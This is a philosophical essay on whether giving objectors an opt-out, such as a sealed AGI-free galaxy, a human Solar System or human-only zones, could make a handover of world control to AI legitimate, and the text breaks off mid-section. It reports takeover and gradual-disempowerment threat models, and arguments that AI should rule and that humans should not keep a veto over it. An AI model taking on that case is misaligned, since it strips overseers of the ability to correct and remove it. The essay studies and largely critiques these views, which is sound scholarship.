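# Does a right to opt out make handing the world to AI legitimate?

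## The consent problem in handing the world to AI

In debates about the long-run future of AI, a handover is a transfer of final control over the world's large decisions and resources from humans to AI systems. Some writers hope for one because they think sufficiently wise AI systems would decide better than people do, while others rank it among the worst things AI could bring about. The consent problem is the objection that a handover is wrong if somebody imposes it on people who have not agreed to it, however well the AI systems would decide. One proposed answer is an opt-out, an offer to let everyone who objects live outside the world that AI runs.

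Suppose a council of governments and AI companies announces that, from a set date, AI systems will write the laws, set the budgets, command the armies and decide what happens to the resources of the solar system and beyond. Anyone who objects can tick a box on a form and receive a home in an enclave, a territory set aside for refusers where AI will have no part in human life. Everyone else becomes an accepter and lives under the new arrangement. A schoolteacher who reads the form doesn't doubt the systems' competence, and she believes the council's forecast that her pupils will be richer and healthier. She objects because nobody asked her whether the council could do this at all, and the form only lets her choose whether to live in an enclave.

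The scene is invented, but people have proposed such offers. An online essay, *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, describes a version in which the enclave is a whole galaxy. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI's runaway self-improvement, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) According to the essay, a runaway AI would almost certainly not honour the promise. The essay describes the offer to make people who trust such an AI picture how much it would have to get right, not to give permission to go ahead. Even if somebody could keep the promise, it would be unclear whether the offer answers the schoolteacher.

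### Control and replacement

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, in control or altogether. The word comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, and in 2026 a critic of the view split it into two claims that people often confuse. Control successionism is the claim that human judgement should not steer the future. In its mildest form, this means only that AI might make better institutions possible. In its strong form, AI systems acting on their own volition would steer the world and even individual lives. Experiential successionism is the claim that a universe with no humans or other organic life, only AI systems that have experiences, could be as good as ours or better.

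A person can accept that AI should take control without accepting that it should replace humans. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) comes close to this position in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The pseudonymous essayist, who wrote the piece as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, wants AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions but suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system. Under that kind of handover, someone who opts out stands to lose a share in running things. Under a replacement, the enclave for those who opt out might be the only place where humans continue to exist, so offering it starts to look less like a courtesy than a condition of survival.

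Someone who agrees only to a transfer of control may also be agreeing to further losses, depending on what the AI systems do with that control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a mild case, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence over the economy, and a severe one, in which AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials until even basic needs become hard to meet. They think the severe case could plausibly end in extinction.

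"Final control" also needs careful definition, because people already leave a great deal to machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, always relative to who holds it and at what level. After the handover, the schoolteacher might still run her classroom and household and vote for her town council, but no human would set the goals that limit all of those. Software that routes aircraft is not a handover as long as people decide what the airports are for. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work the paper summarises, uses the word disenfranchisement for the case where AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. A handover could bring this about without what he calls domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people.

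### One decision or many small ones

In much of the older writing on AI risk, AI systems seize control quickly, without announcement and against everyone's wishes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith in that tradition. A seizure plainly lacks consent, but it is not a decision that anyone could try to justify by letting people opt out. A right to opt out fits more naturally with a handover that people choose.

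A third possibility is that people hand over control without ever choosing to. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them by voting and spending, and partly because they cannot run without human work. If machines do the work, these systems no longer depend on people, and people's power to steer them weakens too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to look after citizens whose labour it no longer needs. Firms and governments that resist the change fall behind those that don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process among managers and armies, in which control slips away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Eventually a country cannot remove AI from its defences without endangering itself. *AI Researchers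 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the losses of control may be too subtle for anyone to detect before humans have ceded authority.

If the handover is gradual, there is no single date on which to offer people the chance to opt out. Bentham's Bulldog disagrees, arguing that even a slow handover contains discrete decisions. AI systems could do much of the world's work and take part in its culture without running it, so somebody would eventually have to give them control of the legal system. This seems right about formal authority but doubtful about effective control. A parliament can keep all its formal powers and still approve whatever the systems recommend, because no member can check the recommendations and rival countries are not waiting. Any later vote to make the arrangement official would ratify a transfer of control that had already happened.

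Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the systems and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. It becomes permanent disempowerment when the loss of influence is lasting and there is no realistic way to restore it. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but it makes consent hard to seek, because the step that most needs consent is the one that makes the loss permanent, and people may only be able to identify that step afterwards.

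### Why agreement is hard to get

Consent is a person's own agreement to a particular arrangement, from someone who understands roughly what it involves and could have said no. A person can benefit from an arrangement without consenting to it. If a surgeon operates on a patient against his will, the patient has not consented, even if the operation cures him. Likewise, the schoolteacher can grant that she would benefit from the handover and still not have agreed to it.

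The strictest standard of consent would require everybody to agree. This would give each of about eight billion people a veto, and some would certainly use it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for international action against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that some researchers regard building it without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition. Some signatories might still accept a handover to well-tested systems, but it is very unlikely that all of them would. A universal veto would also harm people who had not consented to going without superintelligence, such as someone with an illness that only it could cure. No existing state meets the standard of unanimous consent either.

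A majority vote is the usual way to overcome a veto, but it settles the matter for the losers only if they already belong to the body that voted and accept that its votes count for them. The schoolteacher more or less accepts this about her country's elections. No worldwide electorate exists that she or anyone else accepts in the same way, and the council in the scene cannot create one by holding a ballot, because she also disputes its right to decide who can vote.

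Who is allowed to vote can also decide the result. According to Bentham's Bulldog, one of the more promising routes to a handover is to give political rights to digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences and interests of their own. There could be so many of them that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. Bentham's Bulldog repeats Bostrom's estimate that digital minds might outnumber humans a quadrillion to one, but warns against taking the figure literally. Even nine billion digital voters could approve a handover that all eight billion human voters opposed. The real decision would have been made earlier, when someone gave the nine billion the vote. Bentham's Bulldog replies that excluding them would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. That is a serious point if such minds exist and have interests, but it leaves open who gets to vote on whether to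 include them.

Handing the world to AI differs from most political decisions because it may be impossible to undo. Someone who loses an ordinary election can try again in a few years, which is a large part of why losing is tolerable. Rost surveys several theories of authority that do not require the governed to choose their rulers, and finds that even the most accommodating, which treats the state as a trustee for its people, requires that the people can take the power back. His example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because the dictator's advantage over everyone else was limited, he lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have suffered for staying. An AI system far more capable than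 its overseers would weaken all three conditions.

Bentham's Bulldog does include a safeguard against lock-in among the conditions for a handover, which is that the AI systems must be willing to change their values in light of new arguments. This would let the systems correct themselves, but the schoolteacher wants to know whether she and others could remove them. The essay compares a handover to representative democracy, where voters can remove representatives they dislike without waiting for them to change their minds.

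A permanent handover would also affect future generations, who cannot be asked for their consent. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, a co-author of the disempowerment paper, complains that successionists tend to avoid the questions of who has the right to decide and whether replacement should go ahead if living people do not agree to it. He also denies that people alive today have any right to make extinction-level decisions for everyone who might come later. His claim that most humans want their children to inherit the future is plausible, though he cites no survey. He allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose a handover after long reflection, and he regards that as a very different case. The people choosing would know more, but their descendants would still have no say in the decision.

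### Good results and the right to decide

The schoolteacher's complaint rests on the idea of legitimacy, the standing to make a decision that others have a duty to accept. Legitimacy is separate from whether the decision has good results. Rost draws on the political philosopher David Estlund, who calls inferring legitimacy from good results the "expert/boss fallacy", because knowing better than someone does not by itself make you their boss. Rost illustrates this with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a proprietary program that scored offenders' risk of reoffending, but required warnings about its limits and did not let the score determine a sentence. Later research suggested that the program did no better than untrained volunteers, but on Estlund's argument the court's restriction would make sense even for a program that outperformed every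 judge in the state.

Legitimacy also has a sociological meaning. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word for whether people recognise power as bound by rules, justified and rooted in institutions that represent them. In this sense, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis if the public did not accept it. The consent problem, by contrast, concerns whether a ruler has the right to rule. Public acceptance is evidence about that right, but it can be poor evidence, because people might come to accept a ruler who lacks it, particularly one who is good at persuasion.

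Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only as a means to good decisions. If so, a large enough improvement in decisions would justify rule by AI. Rost considers this the strongest argument for it, but objects on practical grounds that someone has to judge whether the results are good, and if only the AI can do that, the people it governs have to rely on its own assessment.

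Legitimacy does not always need consent, either. Parents have authority over small children who never agreed to it. So there are two ways to answer the schoolteacher. One is to show that the handover did not need her agreement, and the other is to show that it does not, in the relevant sense, affect anyone who withheld agreement. The opt-out is meant to show the second.

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an arrangement one dislikes "exit" and staying to try to change it "voice." The council's form offers the schoolteacher exit, but she was asking for voice.

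The argument for the opt-out is that if everyone who objects to a handover can live outside it, then AI rules only those who chose to live under it, and nobody can complain that they did not consent. Whether the argument succeeds depends on four questions. Does staying in the AI-run world, or never returning an opt-out form, count as consent? Could a person choose the enclave without giving up most of what makes life worth living? Who is entitled to everything outside the enclave, which in the galaxy version is nearly all of the reachable universe? And can a right to leave replace a say in what happens to the world one is leaving?

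## What has been offered to people who refuse

Writers on AI have described several versions of the offer on the council's form, though few were trying to answer someone like the schoolteacher. One wants people who are optimistic about runaway AI to think harder, and another wants to help whoever shapes the far future to reason without fear. The terms also differ. The schoolteacher would be in a very different position if each living person could choose a sealed galaxy than if humanity as a whole were promised it could keep the Solar System.

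### A galaxy without AGI

The most detailed terms are in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, an essay posted under the name kh. It proposes that anyone who lets an AI improve itself, or lets AI systems outpace humans by some other route, should give every human now alive the choice to live in a galaxy where AGI is permanently banned. The only exception would be the AI that enforces the ban, which would probably have to stay more capable than the residents forever but would otherwise keep out of their lives.

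A person who chose the galaxy would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Many people would have chosen to stay behind, and kh leaves open how familiar institutions would keep running without them. The schoolteacher might find a school with only a third of its staff and a hospital with no anaesthetists. The offer covers all humans now alive, including her pupils, but the essay doesn't discuss who would choose for a seven-year-old. Anyone born in the galaxy later would live with a choice their parents or more distant ancestors had made.

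Nothing from the rest of the universe could affect the galaxy, and its residents would probably be unable to see what happened elsewhere. kh suggests this could be done by picking a place so remote that the expansion of the universe hides all outside civilisation from it. The refusers might spend a very long time in frozen sleep before the galaxy was ready. The essay describes no way back, and in this version there could hardly be one, since the expansion would also stop travellers from reaching the rest of civilisation.

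Isolation protects the residents from interference but also cuts them off from help. kh accepts that the rest of the universe would do nothing if the residents squandered their resources, killed themselves with engineered pathogens, became fascist or ran a vast torture operation. That is hard to accept on behalf of a child born into such a regime, who would have nobody to appeal to and nowhere to go. But letting outsiders step in to rescue people would make the AI-run civilisation the judge of when the enclave had gone wrong, and the refusers moved there to get away from that kind of supervision.

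The essay also sets conditions on how people choose. AI should influence a person's thinking as little as possible before they are asked. Manipulation is not allowed, and any that has already happened should be undone as far as possible. Ideally, kh writes, one would ask each person as they were before AGI. The simplest way would be to ask everybody now, but they would be choosing between a world they know and one that nobody has seen. Asking later would give people better information, but AI would have had more time to influence them. No other offer discussed here addresses this problem as carefully, though the essay doesn't resolve it.

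It is also unclear what "AGI-free" rules out. People might gradually add technological parts to their brains until those parts did most of the thinking, or run a copy of a human mind on a computer. kh would like humans to be able to become vastly more intelligent, provided they do so slowly and thoughtfully, and doubts that anyone could write a ban in advance that allows this. The rule could be left loose for the enforcing AI to interpret, but that would give the AI a lot of discretion. For example, it could rule that a memory implant broke the ban, overruling the residents on a question about their own development.

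Some variants in the essay ease these problems. The wording of a ban lasting 100 or 1,000 years would have to stay clear only for that long, and the residents could reconsider AI after much more thought. But people who moved to get away from AI would only have postponed the question for their descendants. In another variant, each person branches into two copies, one of whom moves to the galaxy while the other stays in the AI-run world. This might suit someone torn between two lives. It would do less for the schoolteacher, because one of her copies would be living under the arrangement she had refused.

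kh also considers letting AI do more for the residents. It could prevent unwanted deaths, supply some new technologies or better textbooks, guard a democratic system, or provide services that the residents jointly request. Each of these would change human life a great deal, and kh is wary of all of them, arguing that people should take time to work out how to live with a major change when they make one. The proposed guard for democracy raises a further difficulty, which kh notices: the residents might one day want to change the system that the AI was guarding.

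In the main proposal all the refusers share a single galaxy, although kh roughly estimates that there are about ten reachable galaxies for each person alive. There could instead be many AI-free galaxies with different rules. Each person might design the starting state of one and invite friends to send a clone to live there. One reader objected that humanity would then lose its unity, splitting into a million or a billion galaxies according to exactly how much AI each person wanted. The reader wanted to shield people from AI without isolating them from one another. This objection is stronger against the private galaxies than against the main proposal, which keeps the refusers together. kh gives a similar reason for a common galaxy, which is that people's thinking, and especially their sense of what is valuable, probably needs other people to work properly.

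kh would prefer that nobody needed the galaxy at all. A footnote in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* puts three other requests first: don't start a runaway process, think more, and try to shut down all attempts to build AGI, including your own lab's. kh puts the chance of a future in which each living person gets a real share of the universe's resources below 1%, and agrees with critics that aiming for the AI-free galaxy would barely improve the odds. The request works mainly as a test. People who expect that letting Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, improve itself and then rule forever would go well should, according to kh, also expect it to be able to keep everyone's hands off one galaxy for trillions of years.

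kh has a moral reason too. Each living person could go on to develop projects, traditions and ways of thinking of their own, and kh thinks this deserves much more respect than the lives of merely possible people. On this view it would be wrong to kill the existing humans and replace them with others, however happy the replacements were. The essay therefore treats life in an AGI-free world as something each person has a right to, and asks for it from "whoever is subjecting everyone to the end of the human era". That is a demand for a minimum from somebody who is already imposing a handover.

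### Keeping the Solar System for humans

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a short online essay, starts from a worry about human judgement. It assumes that people have made AI safe and that humans will probably decide what happens to the universe. They could fill it with biological humans much like those alive today, or with something far stranger, such as digital humans or matter turned into computers. The essay argues that a digital future could be thousands or millions of times better than a biological one if a digital human's life is worth as much as a biological human's, digital humans use fewer resources, and a universe with more people in it is better.

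The people weighing up these futures would also be deciding whether something else should replace them, so they have a strong incentive to settle on values under which they survive. *Sanctuary for Humans* compares this to reasoning with a gun pointed at one's head. People may also suspect that those in charge want a future without humans for no good reason, and become averse to the whole line of thought. The essay proposes promising sanctuary, indefinitely and in advance, to everyone now alive, by walling off the Earth or the Solar System for humans only. The decision-makers could then consider the rest of the universe without fearing for their lives. The sanctuary would take up at most one star system out of perhaps a septillion (a one followed by 24 zeros).

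The promise would probably reduce the fear of death if people believed it. It would not affect other reasons for wanting a human future, such as the hope that one's grandchildren will live among the stars, and those reasons are not obviously biases. It could also create a bias in the other direction, because people whose own lives are secure may find it easier to disregard everyone else's, including those of future generations who would otherwise have had more than one star system to live in.

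A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* distinguishes humanity getting to live from humanity keeping control of the future, and thinks that even an AI that cared only a little about humans might let them live. The sanctuary by itself guarantees only survival. In the essay humans also decide what happens to everything else, so strictly speaking there is no handover to opt out of. But the schoolteacher would still want to know which humans decide. The essay promises her a home but doesn't say whether she gets a vote on the rest of the universe, who would enforce the promise, or what she could do if somebody broke it.

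Bentham's Bulldog would set aside much the same territory, giving humans "unfettered control over the solar system" and a large slice of other resources, but would have AI systems direct the rest towards whatever they judged morally most important. Most people care mainly about the Earth and its surroundings, and not very much about galaxies that would take an extremely long time to reach. Somebody who wants as much value as possible in the universe cares mostly about those galaxies, because nearly all the resources are there. The essay presents the division as a deal in which each side could get most of what it wants while the other gives up little. Bentham's Bulldog expects that humans might go on making serious moral errors in their own region, but thinks better decisions everywhere else would make up for this.

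The deal looks less attractive to people who do care what happens far away. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that most people might be horrified if the best use of distant resources resembled the repugnant conclusion, an enormous population whose lives are each barely worth living. Someone content to keep the Earth might still not want AI to do that with the rest of the universe. Distance also doesn't answer the schoolteacher's objection, because the council doesn't gain the right to make a decision just because its effects are far away.

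Unlike the galaxy, the compromise is offered to humans collectively. The schoolteacher wouldn't have to fill in a form, and she could refuse AI rule without giving up her town and her job, which is a real advantage. If anyone moved, it would be the people who wanted to live under AI. But she would have no protection against other humans. If they voted to let AI run the Earth as well, Bentham's Bulldog's terms would give her nowhere else to go, while kh's terms would let her leave however the majority voted.

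Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that if the handover happens early, there should ideally be a legal process, comparable to a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control. This would give people some of the power of removal that the schoolteacher wants. But the suggestion covers only an early handover, and the rest of the essay gives reasons to drop it later. Bentham's Bulldog argues against a human veto over AI's decisions by comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If that comparison is right, letting humans take back control makes less sense as AI improves. Humans would also need a way to enforce a decision to take back control against systems that by then ran most of what they depended on.

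### Zones and private worlds

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a smaller-scale arrangement, which he calls a libertarian utopia, as one of twelve possible futures with AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a world where humans, cyborgs, uploads (human minds running on computers) and superintelligences live together in peace thanks to property rights. Tegmark divides the Earth into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. The human-only zones exclude human-level AI and technologically enhanced people, and life there resembles life today, except that people are richer and healthier. Since the zones share one planet, someone who regretted choosing a human-only zone could presumably move out.

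The residents' only protection is their property rights, which would probably not be enough. Beings much more capable than the landowners would have the means and a motive to take the land. Even if nobody could break the rules, a clever enough machine might trick people into signing their property away. The arrangement also reserves no land for people who have lost theirs, so a refuser who sold in a bad year might have no human-only zone to return to.

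Tegmark doesn't recommend this future. He describes a range of futures to get readers to ask which they would want. In another, which Conn lists as the "zookeeper" scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. A human-only zone and a zoo might look alike from outside, since each is a bounded area in which more powerful beings let humans live. The zone is better because its residents chose it and own the land, so it matters a great deal whether they chose freely and whether their ownership is secure.

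The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *Personal Universes* (2019), where each person gets a simulated world that a superintelligent AI fits to that person's values. His aim is technical. Separate worlds would spare designers who want an AI to serve everybody from having to combine the values of billions of people, many of which conflict. But this is a strange offer to make to refusers. A world better fitted to her preferences would not answer the schoolteacher's objection, and because an AI would run everything around her, she would depend on it more than an accepter in an ordinary AI-run city.

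Private worlds also raise the question of whether any shared law would apply inside them. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* points out that if everyone gets a share of the universe to use as they like, 0.1% of people can create something in theirs that 95% strongly want not to exist, such as the torture of copies of a controversial politician. Another participant replies that some general laws should apply to every share. That seems right, but somebody would have to write and enforce those laws, and people would reasonably want a say in them. kh would instead leave the people in the AI-free galaxy alone whatever they did. Refusers would then escape outside rule completely, but nobody outside could protect them from each other.

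In the same discussion, the first commenter asks how anyone could give most of a galaxy to a person who thinks the stars are fake, since any scheme for carrying out that person's wishes would produce results nobody really wanted. The reply is that people should at first have a say in their share without unlimited control of it, and should have an immense amount of time to become smarter before they decide in detail. The commenter doubts that this solves much, because someone would have to decide how to upgrade people, and the changes might leave little of the original person. This is a difficulty for any offer that hands out resources on a cosmic scale, but less of one for a refuser who wants a town, a school and some say in how they are run.

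### The terms side by side

None of these writers argues that making the offer would give anyone the right to hand over the world. Bentham's Bulldog comes closest, since the Solar System compromise is part of a reply to the charge that a handover would disenfranchise people. But the essay's case for a handover rests mainly on the quality of AI's decisions. Anyone who wants to use an opt-out to make a handover legitimate will have to make that argument and settle several terms that the offers leave open.

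| Offer | Who may take it | Where | Share of resources | Who protects it | Way back | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* | Each human now alive, individually | A sealed galaxy with a ban on AGI | One galaxy, perhaps more if many people go | An AI that enforces the ban | None in the main version; some variants end the ban after 100 or 1,000 years | To test confidence in a self-improving AI and demand a minimum for living people |
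| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Everyone now alive, as a group | The Earth or the Solar System | One planet or star system | Open | None; the sanctuary is permanent | To free decision-makers from fear for their own survival |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Humanity as a whole | The Solar System | The Solar System and a large slice of other resources | Open | A legal process for humans to retake control, if the handover comes early | To let humans keep the decisions they care about most |
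| Tegmark's libertarian scenario | People who prefer a human-only zone | Zones on Earth | What the residents own | Property rights | Presumably, by moving out | To illustrate one possible future |
| Yampolskiy's personal universes | Each person, individually | A simulated world of their own | The computing power to run it | The AI that runs the simulation | Depends on that AI | To avoid having to combine conflicting values |

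## The case that a way out is enough

None of the offers comes with a full argument that a right to leave would make a handover legitimate. Political philosophers have argued for something close to it, though, because ordinary governments face a version of the schoolteacher's complaint. Hardly any state has ever asked its citizens one by one whether they accept its rule. An old reply is that anyone who didn't accept it could have left. Adapted to AI, the reply becomes an argument in five steps:

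1. What makes a handover without consent wrong is that it imposes AI rule on people who have not agreed to it.
2. A handover does not impose AI rule on a refuser who can leave, on fair terms, for a place that AI does not run.
3. An accepter who knew about the offer, could have left on the same terms and stayed has agreed to AI rule.
4. Everyone is either a refuser or an accepter.
5. So a handover with a fair way out imposes AI rule on nobody, and nobody can object to it for lack of consent.

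The conclusion is bold, even though it leaves open whether AI rule would be good and whether the accepters are wise to stay. If it is right, the council could go ahead without a vote or a treaty, as long as each person separately had somewhere to go.

Step 4 is not quite true, because young children and people not yet born have neither accepted nor refused. The best fix comes from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose theory of consent Dietrich (2014) defends in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*. Locke held that a father's promises cannot bind his son once the son is a man. A defender of the opt-out can say the same about parents who choose for their children, and keep the offer open so that each person can decide on reaching adulthood. The refusers' children would then need a way into the AI-run world, and the accepters' children would need a way out. The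 main version of the sealed galaxy in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* does not meet this requirement, because nobody can come back from it.

"Fair terms" is the vaguest phrase in the argument, and the philosophers who came closest to making that argument disagree about how much a way out has to include. Some think it is enough that nobody stops people from leaving. Others think somebody has to provide them with a place to go.

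### Athens and Locke's empty places

The idea goes back at least to Plato, in *The Speech of the Laws*, a passage from the dialogue *Crito*. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito wants him to escape. Socrates imagines the laws of Athens arguing against it. They remind him that any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city works may take his goods and go where he pleases. Anyone who has watched Athens administer justice and still remains "has entered into an implied contract" to obey. The Laws think the evidence that Socrates agreed to this contract is unusually good. He left the city only once for pleasure, to see the games at the Isthmus, and otherwise only on military service. He had his children there. At his trial he could have proposed banishment, but he said he preferred death.

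On these terms, staying counts as agreement only after a person has seen how the city works. That is awkward for the council, because its form has people choose before AI has governed anybody. kh wants to ask people before AI can influence them, whereas the Laws judge a person's answer by how he behaves after years of living in the city. An opt-out could address both concerns by asking people early and again later, but then it has to let them leave late.

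The Laws tell Socrates that a citizen who thinks Athens is wrong may persuade it, obey or leave, and the five steps leave out persuasion. In Hirschman's terms, Athens offers voice as well as exit. The Laws also argue that Socrates owes them obedience because they raised and educated him, as parents would, so their case doesn't rest only on his having stayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* counts at least four kinds of argument in the dialogue.

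Locke puts more weight on staying. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) he holds that only a person's own consent can subject them to a government, so he has to explain how people who never swore allegiance have consented. In sections 119 to 121 he answers that they consent tacitly, through what they do. Anyone who owns or enjoys any part of a government's territory, whether as the owner of an estate, a lodger for a week or a traveller on the highway, tacitly consents to its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. A landowner can end the obligation by selling the land or giving it away, and may then join another commonwealth or agree with others to start a new one in a place that nobody yet possesses.

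Locke's picture suits the grander offers surprisingly well, since a sealed galaxy is about as empty as a place can be. Two of his details fit less well. Land stays under the old government's jurisdiction, so a refuser could sell her house and take the money to the enclave, but could not keep the house itself free of AI rule. Locke also thinks that tacit consent lapses when a person leaves, while someone who has expressly agreed to join a commonwealth is its subject for life unless its government collapses or a public act releases him. If the council followed him, an accepter who signed a form would be less free to leave later than a neighbour who threw the form away and stayed. A defender of the opt-out should probably drop this part of Locke, because a handover is already hard to undo.

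### Many communities under one framework

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) ends with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, with any inhabitants you like, but every inhabitant has the same power and may leave for a world of their own. If you design a world in which everyone waits on you, the others will soon leave. The only worlds that last are those whose members can't imagine another lasting world they would rather live in.

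Real people can't create worlds at will, so Nozick proposes the nearest thing, a framework in which they can form, join and leave communities, and nobody may force a vision of the good life on anyone else. He thinks people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them. A community inside the framework can be far stricter than he would allow a state to be, provided people can leave, so an AI-run city could decide what its residents ate for breakfast.

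Nozick also distinguishes three kinds of utopians. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into their pattern of community. Missionary utopians would try to persuade everyone but would not force them, and existential utopians only want their pattern to exist somewhere, for those who choose it. The framework allows the last two, so someone who wants AI rule could set up an AI-run community and spend a lifetime recruiting for it without wronging anyone. On this view, the council's mistake would be forcing people to live under AI rule, and the opt-out removes that force.

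Nozick's framework is an imperfect fit for a handover to AI, because its communities share a minimal state that protects them all from force and fraud. An AI-run community there would be one of many, and its protector would be separate from it. After a handover, AI would run everything except the enclave, and would probably protect the enclave too. Defenders of the opt-out could answer that a trustworthy AI might be a better neutral guardian than any state has been. Even if so, the people who refused AI rule would depend on the AI's competence and goodwill. Nozick himself notes that real communities affect their neighbours, that learning about the alternatives and moving to them takes effort, and that some communities may try to keep their members ignorant of the others.

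Chandran Kukathas asks for less. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) pictures a free society as a group of islands, each with its own authority, in a sea of mutual toleration. Its basic principle is freedom of association, which implies a freedom to leave. Members need not have chosen their community, and it need not be liberal. A woman who grows up in a strict religious community and never thinks of leaving can be living freely, so long as nobody would hold her there against her conscience. Kukathas also argues that people remain free to leave even when they would lose a great deal by leaving.

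If he is right, step 2 becomes much easier to satisfy. Nobody would have to build the refusers a galaxy or restock their hospitals, only let them leave. Like kh, he would also leave them alone once they had gone, even if their enclave became appalling to outsiders. But the archipelago works as a picture of freedom partly because people who leave one island can go to another. A bare right to leave is a weak answer to the schoolteacher, who would be told that AI rule isn't an imposition because nobody would stop her at the border, even if there were nothing on the other side.

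### Beran's territory for dissenters

The closest precedent for the enclave is in the work of the political philosopher Harry Beran, whose book *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* came out in 1987. He thought that people consent to a state by accepting membership of it, but admitted that no existing state was set up so that people really consented. Horton (1992) writes in *Political Obligation* that Beran was unusual in thinking fairly modest reforms of liberal democracies would fix this.

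One group of reforms makes the act of consent visible. A state could formally ask people on reaching adulthood whether they accept membership, or it could establish a clear convention that continuing to live there, or taking up the rights of a citizen, means yes. As Puryear (2019) explains in *Consent by Residence*, Beran had argued in an earlier article that educated adults already know enough to conclude that by staying they take on a duty to follow the state's rules. They know that staying as adults means accepting full membership of the state, that the state is an association with rules, and that anyone who freely joins such an association takes on a duty to follow its rules. Someone who never puts these facts together may be negligent.

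Puryear goes further and argues that a person can consent without intending to. He once read on a sign at a port terminal in Barbados that anyone who entered thereby consented to a search, and he walked in. He wanted only to reach the town, but he thinks he plainly consented. An accepter who read the council's notice and went on living in the AI-run world because her friends were there would be in much the same position, if leaving was as easy for her as staying out of the terminal was for him.

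To bring as many people as possible under obligations they have consented to, Beran also proposed three ways out: a legal right to emigrate and change nationality, a constitutional right to secede where people want it and it is feasible, and a "dissenters' territory" for those who refuse to consent. Each helps people the others miss. An emigrant needs another country willing to admit her, and moving to another state is no help if she rejects states altogether. Secession works only for people who live close together and mostly agree. Beran briefly considered letting single persons or families secede but, as Klosko (1991) notes in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, did not think the idea worth exploring. The territory is for the scattered dissenters who remain, such as an anarchist in a block of flats whose neighbours are all content with the government. Dietrich, who takes over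 the proposal, describes it as a way back to what Locke called the state of nature, in which people have no government over them.

An alternative is to let her stay in her flat and opt out there. Klosko discusses a similar proposal by the political theorist Michael Walzer, which would let people of nineteen or twenty choose to become "resident aliens at home". They would give up their political rights for good and in return would not have to fight in their country's wars, except to save it from destruction. But they would still have to obey the law, and if people who have expressly refused to consent must obey anyway, consent can't be the source of the duty. They would also still benefit from the order and defence their neighbours provide. Klosko suggests that this may be why Beran seriously considered only alternatives that involve leaving. A refuser who stayed at home in an AI-run city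 would face the same difficulty. If AI systems kept epidemics and crime out of her street, they would protect her whether or not she had agreed to it, and they could hardly stop protecting her alone from epidemics.

Beran required only that the territory for dissenters exist and that people who withheld consent be able to move there. Horton complains that Beran says almost nothing else about it. Beran was more careful about secession, on which he placed demanding conditions of fairness, according to *Secession and Political Capacity*. kh's essay, though strange, says more than Beran does about how much land the dissenters would get, who would defend them and whether they could return.

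Perhaps Beran could be brief about the territory because it was a last resort. Most people unhappy with their state would emigrate or secede, and only a few would need the territory. After a handover of the whole world to AI, there would be no other country to emigrate to, and a group that seceded would need land that AI did not already run. The enclave would have to serve everyone who could have used any of Beran's three exits, which is a good reason to ask far more of it than he asked of his territory.

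Beran answers the objection that such a choice is too harsh to count as free. Somebody with a fatal illness can get treatment only in a hospital, which will admit him only if he promises to follow its rules. A woman wrongly charged with murder will be convicted unless she promises to pay an expensive lawyer. Beran argues that both promises are binding, though the alternatives are death and a false conviction, and that being able to make them makes both people freer. By the same reasoning, an accepter who would rather live without AI but joins the AI-run world because only AI can cure her cancer has still agreed to join it.

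### When nobody hands over anything

The argument changes if there is no council, no date and no form. Suppose a farmer lets an AI system do her accounts and, a few years later, lets it choose her crops. A clinic lets another system make its diagnoses. People buy from AI-run firms because the goods are cheaper, though some of their neighbours choose not to. After thirty years, AI systems make most of the important decisions, though nobody ever decided that they should.

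This version has advantages for a defender of the opt-out. Each accepter chose a product and could often have stopped using it, so nobody has to infer consent from a failure to board a spaceship. A refuser can say no without moving house. She also has no council to complain about, because the change came from millions of people's choices about their own farms, clinics and shopping.

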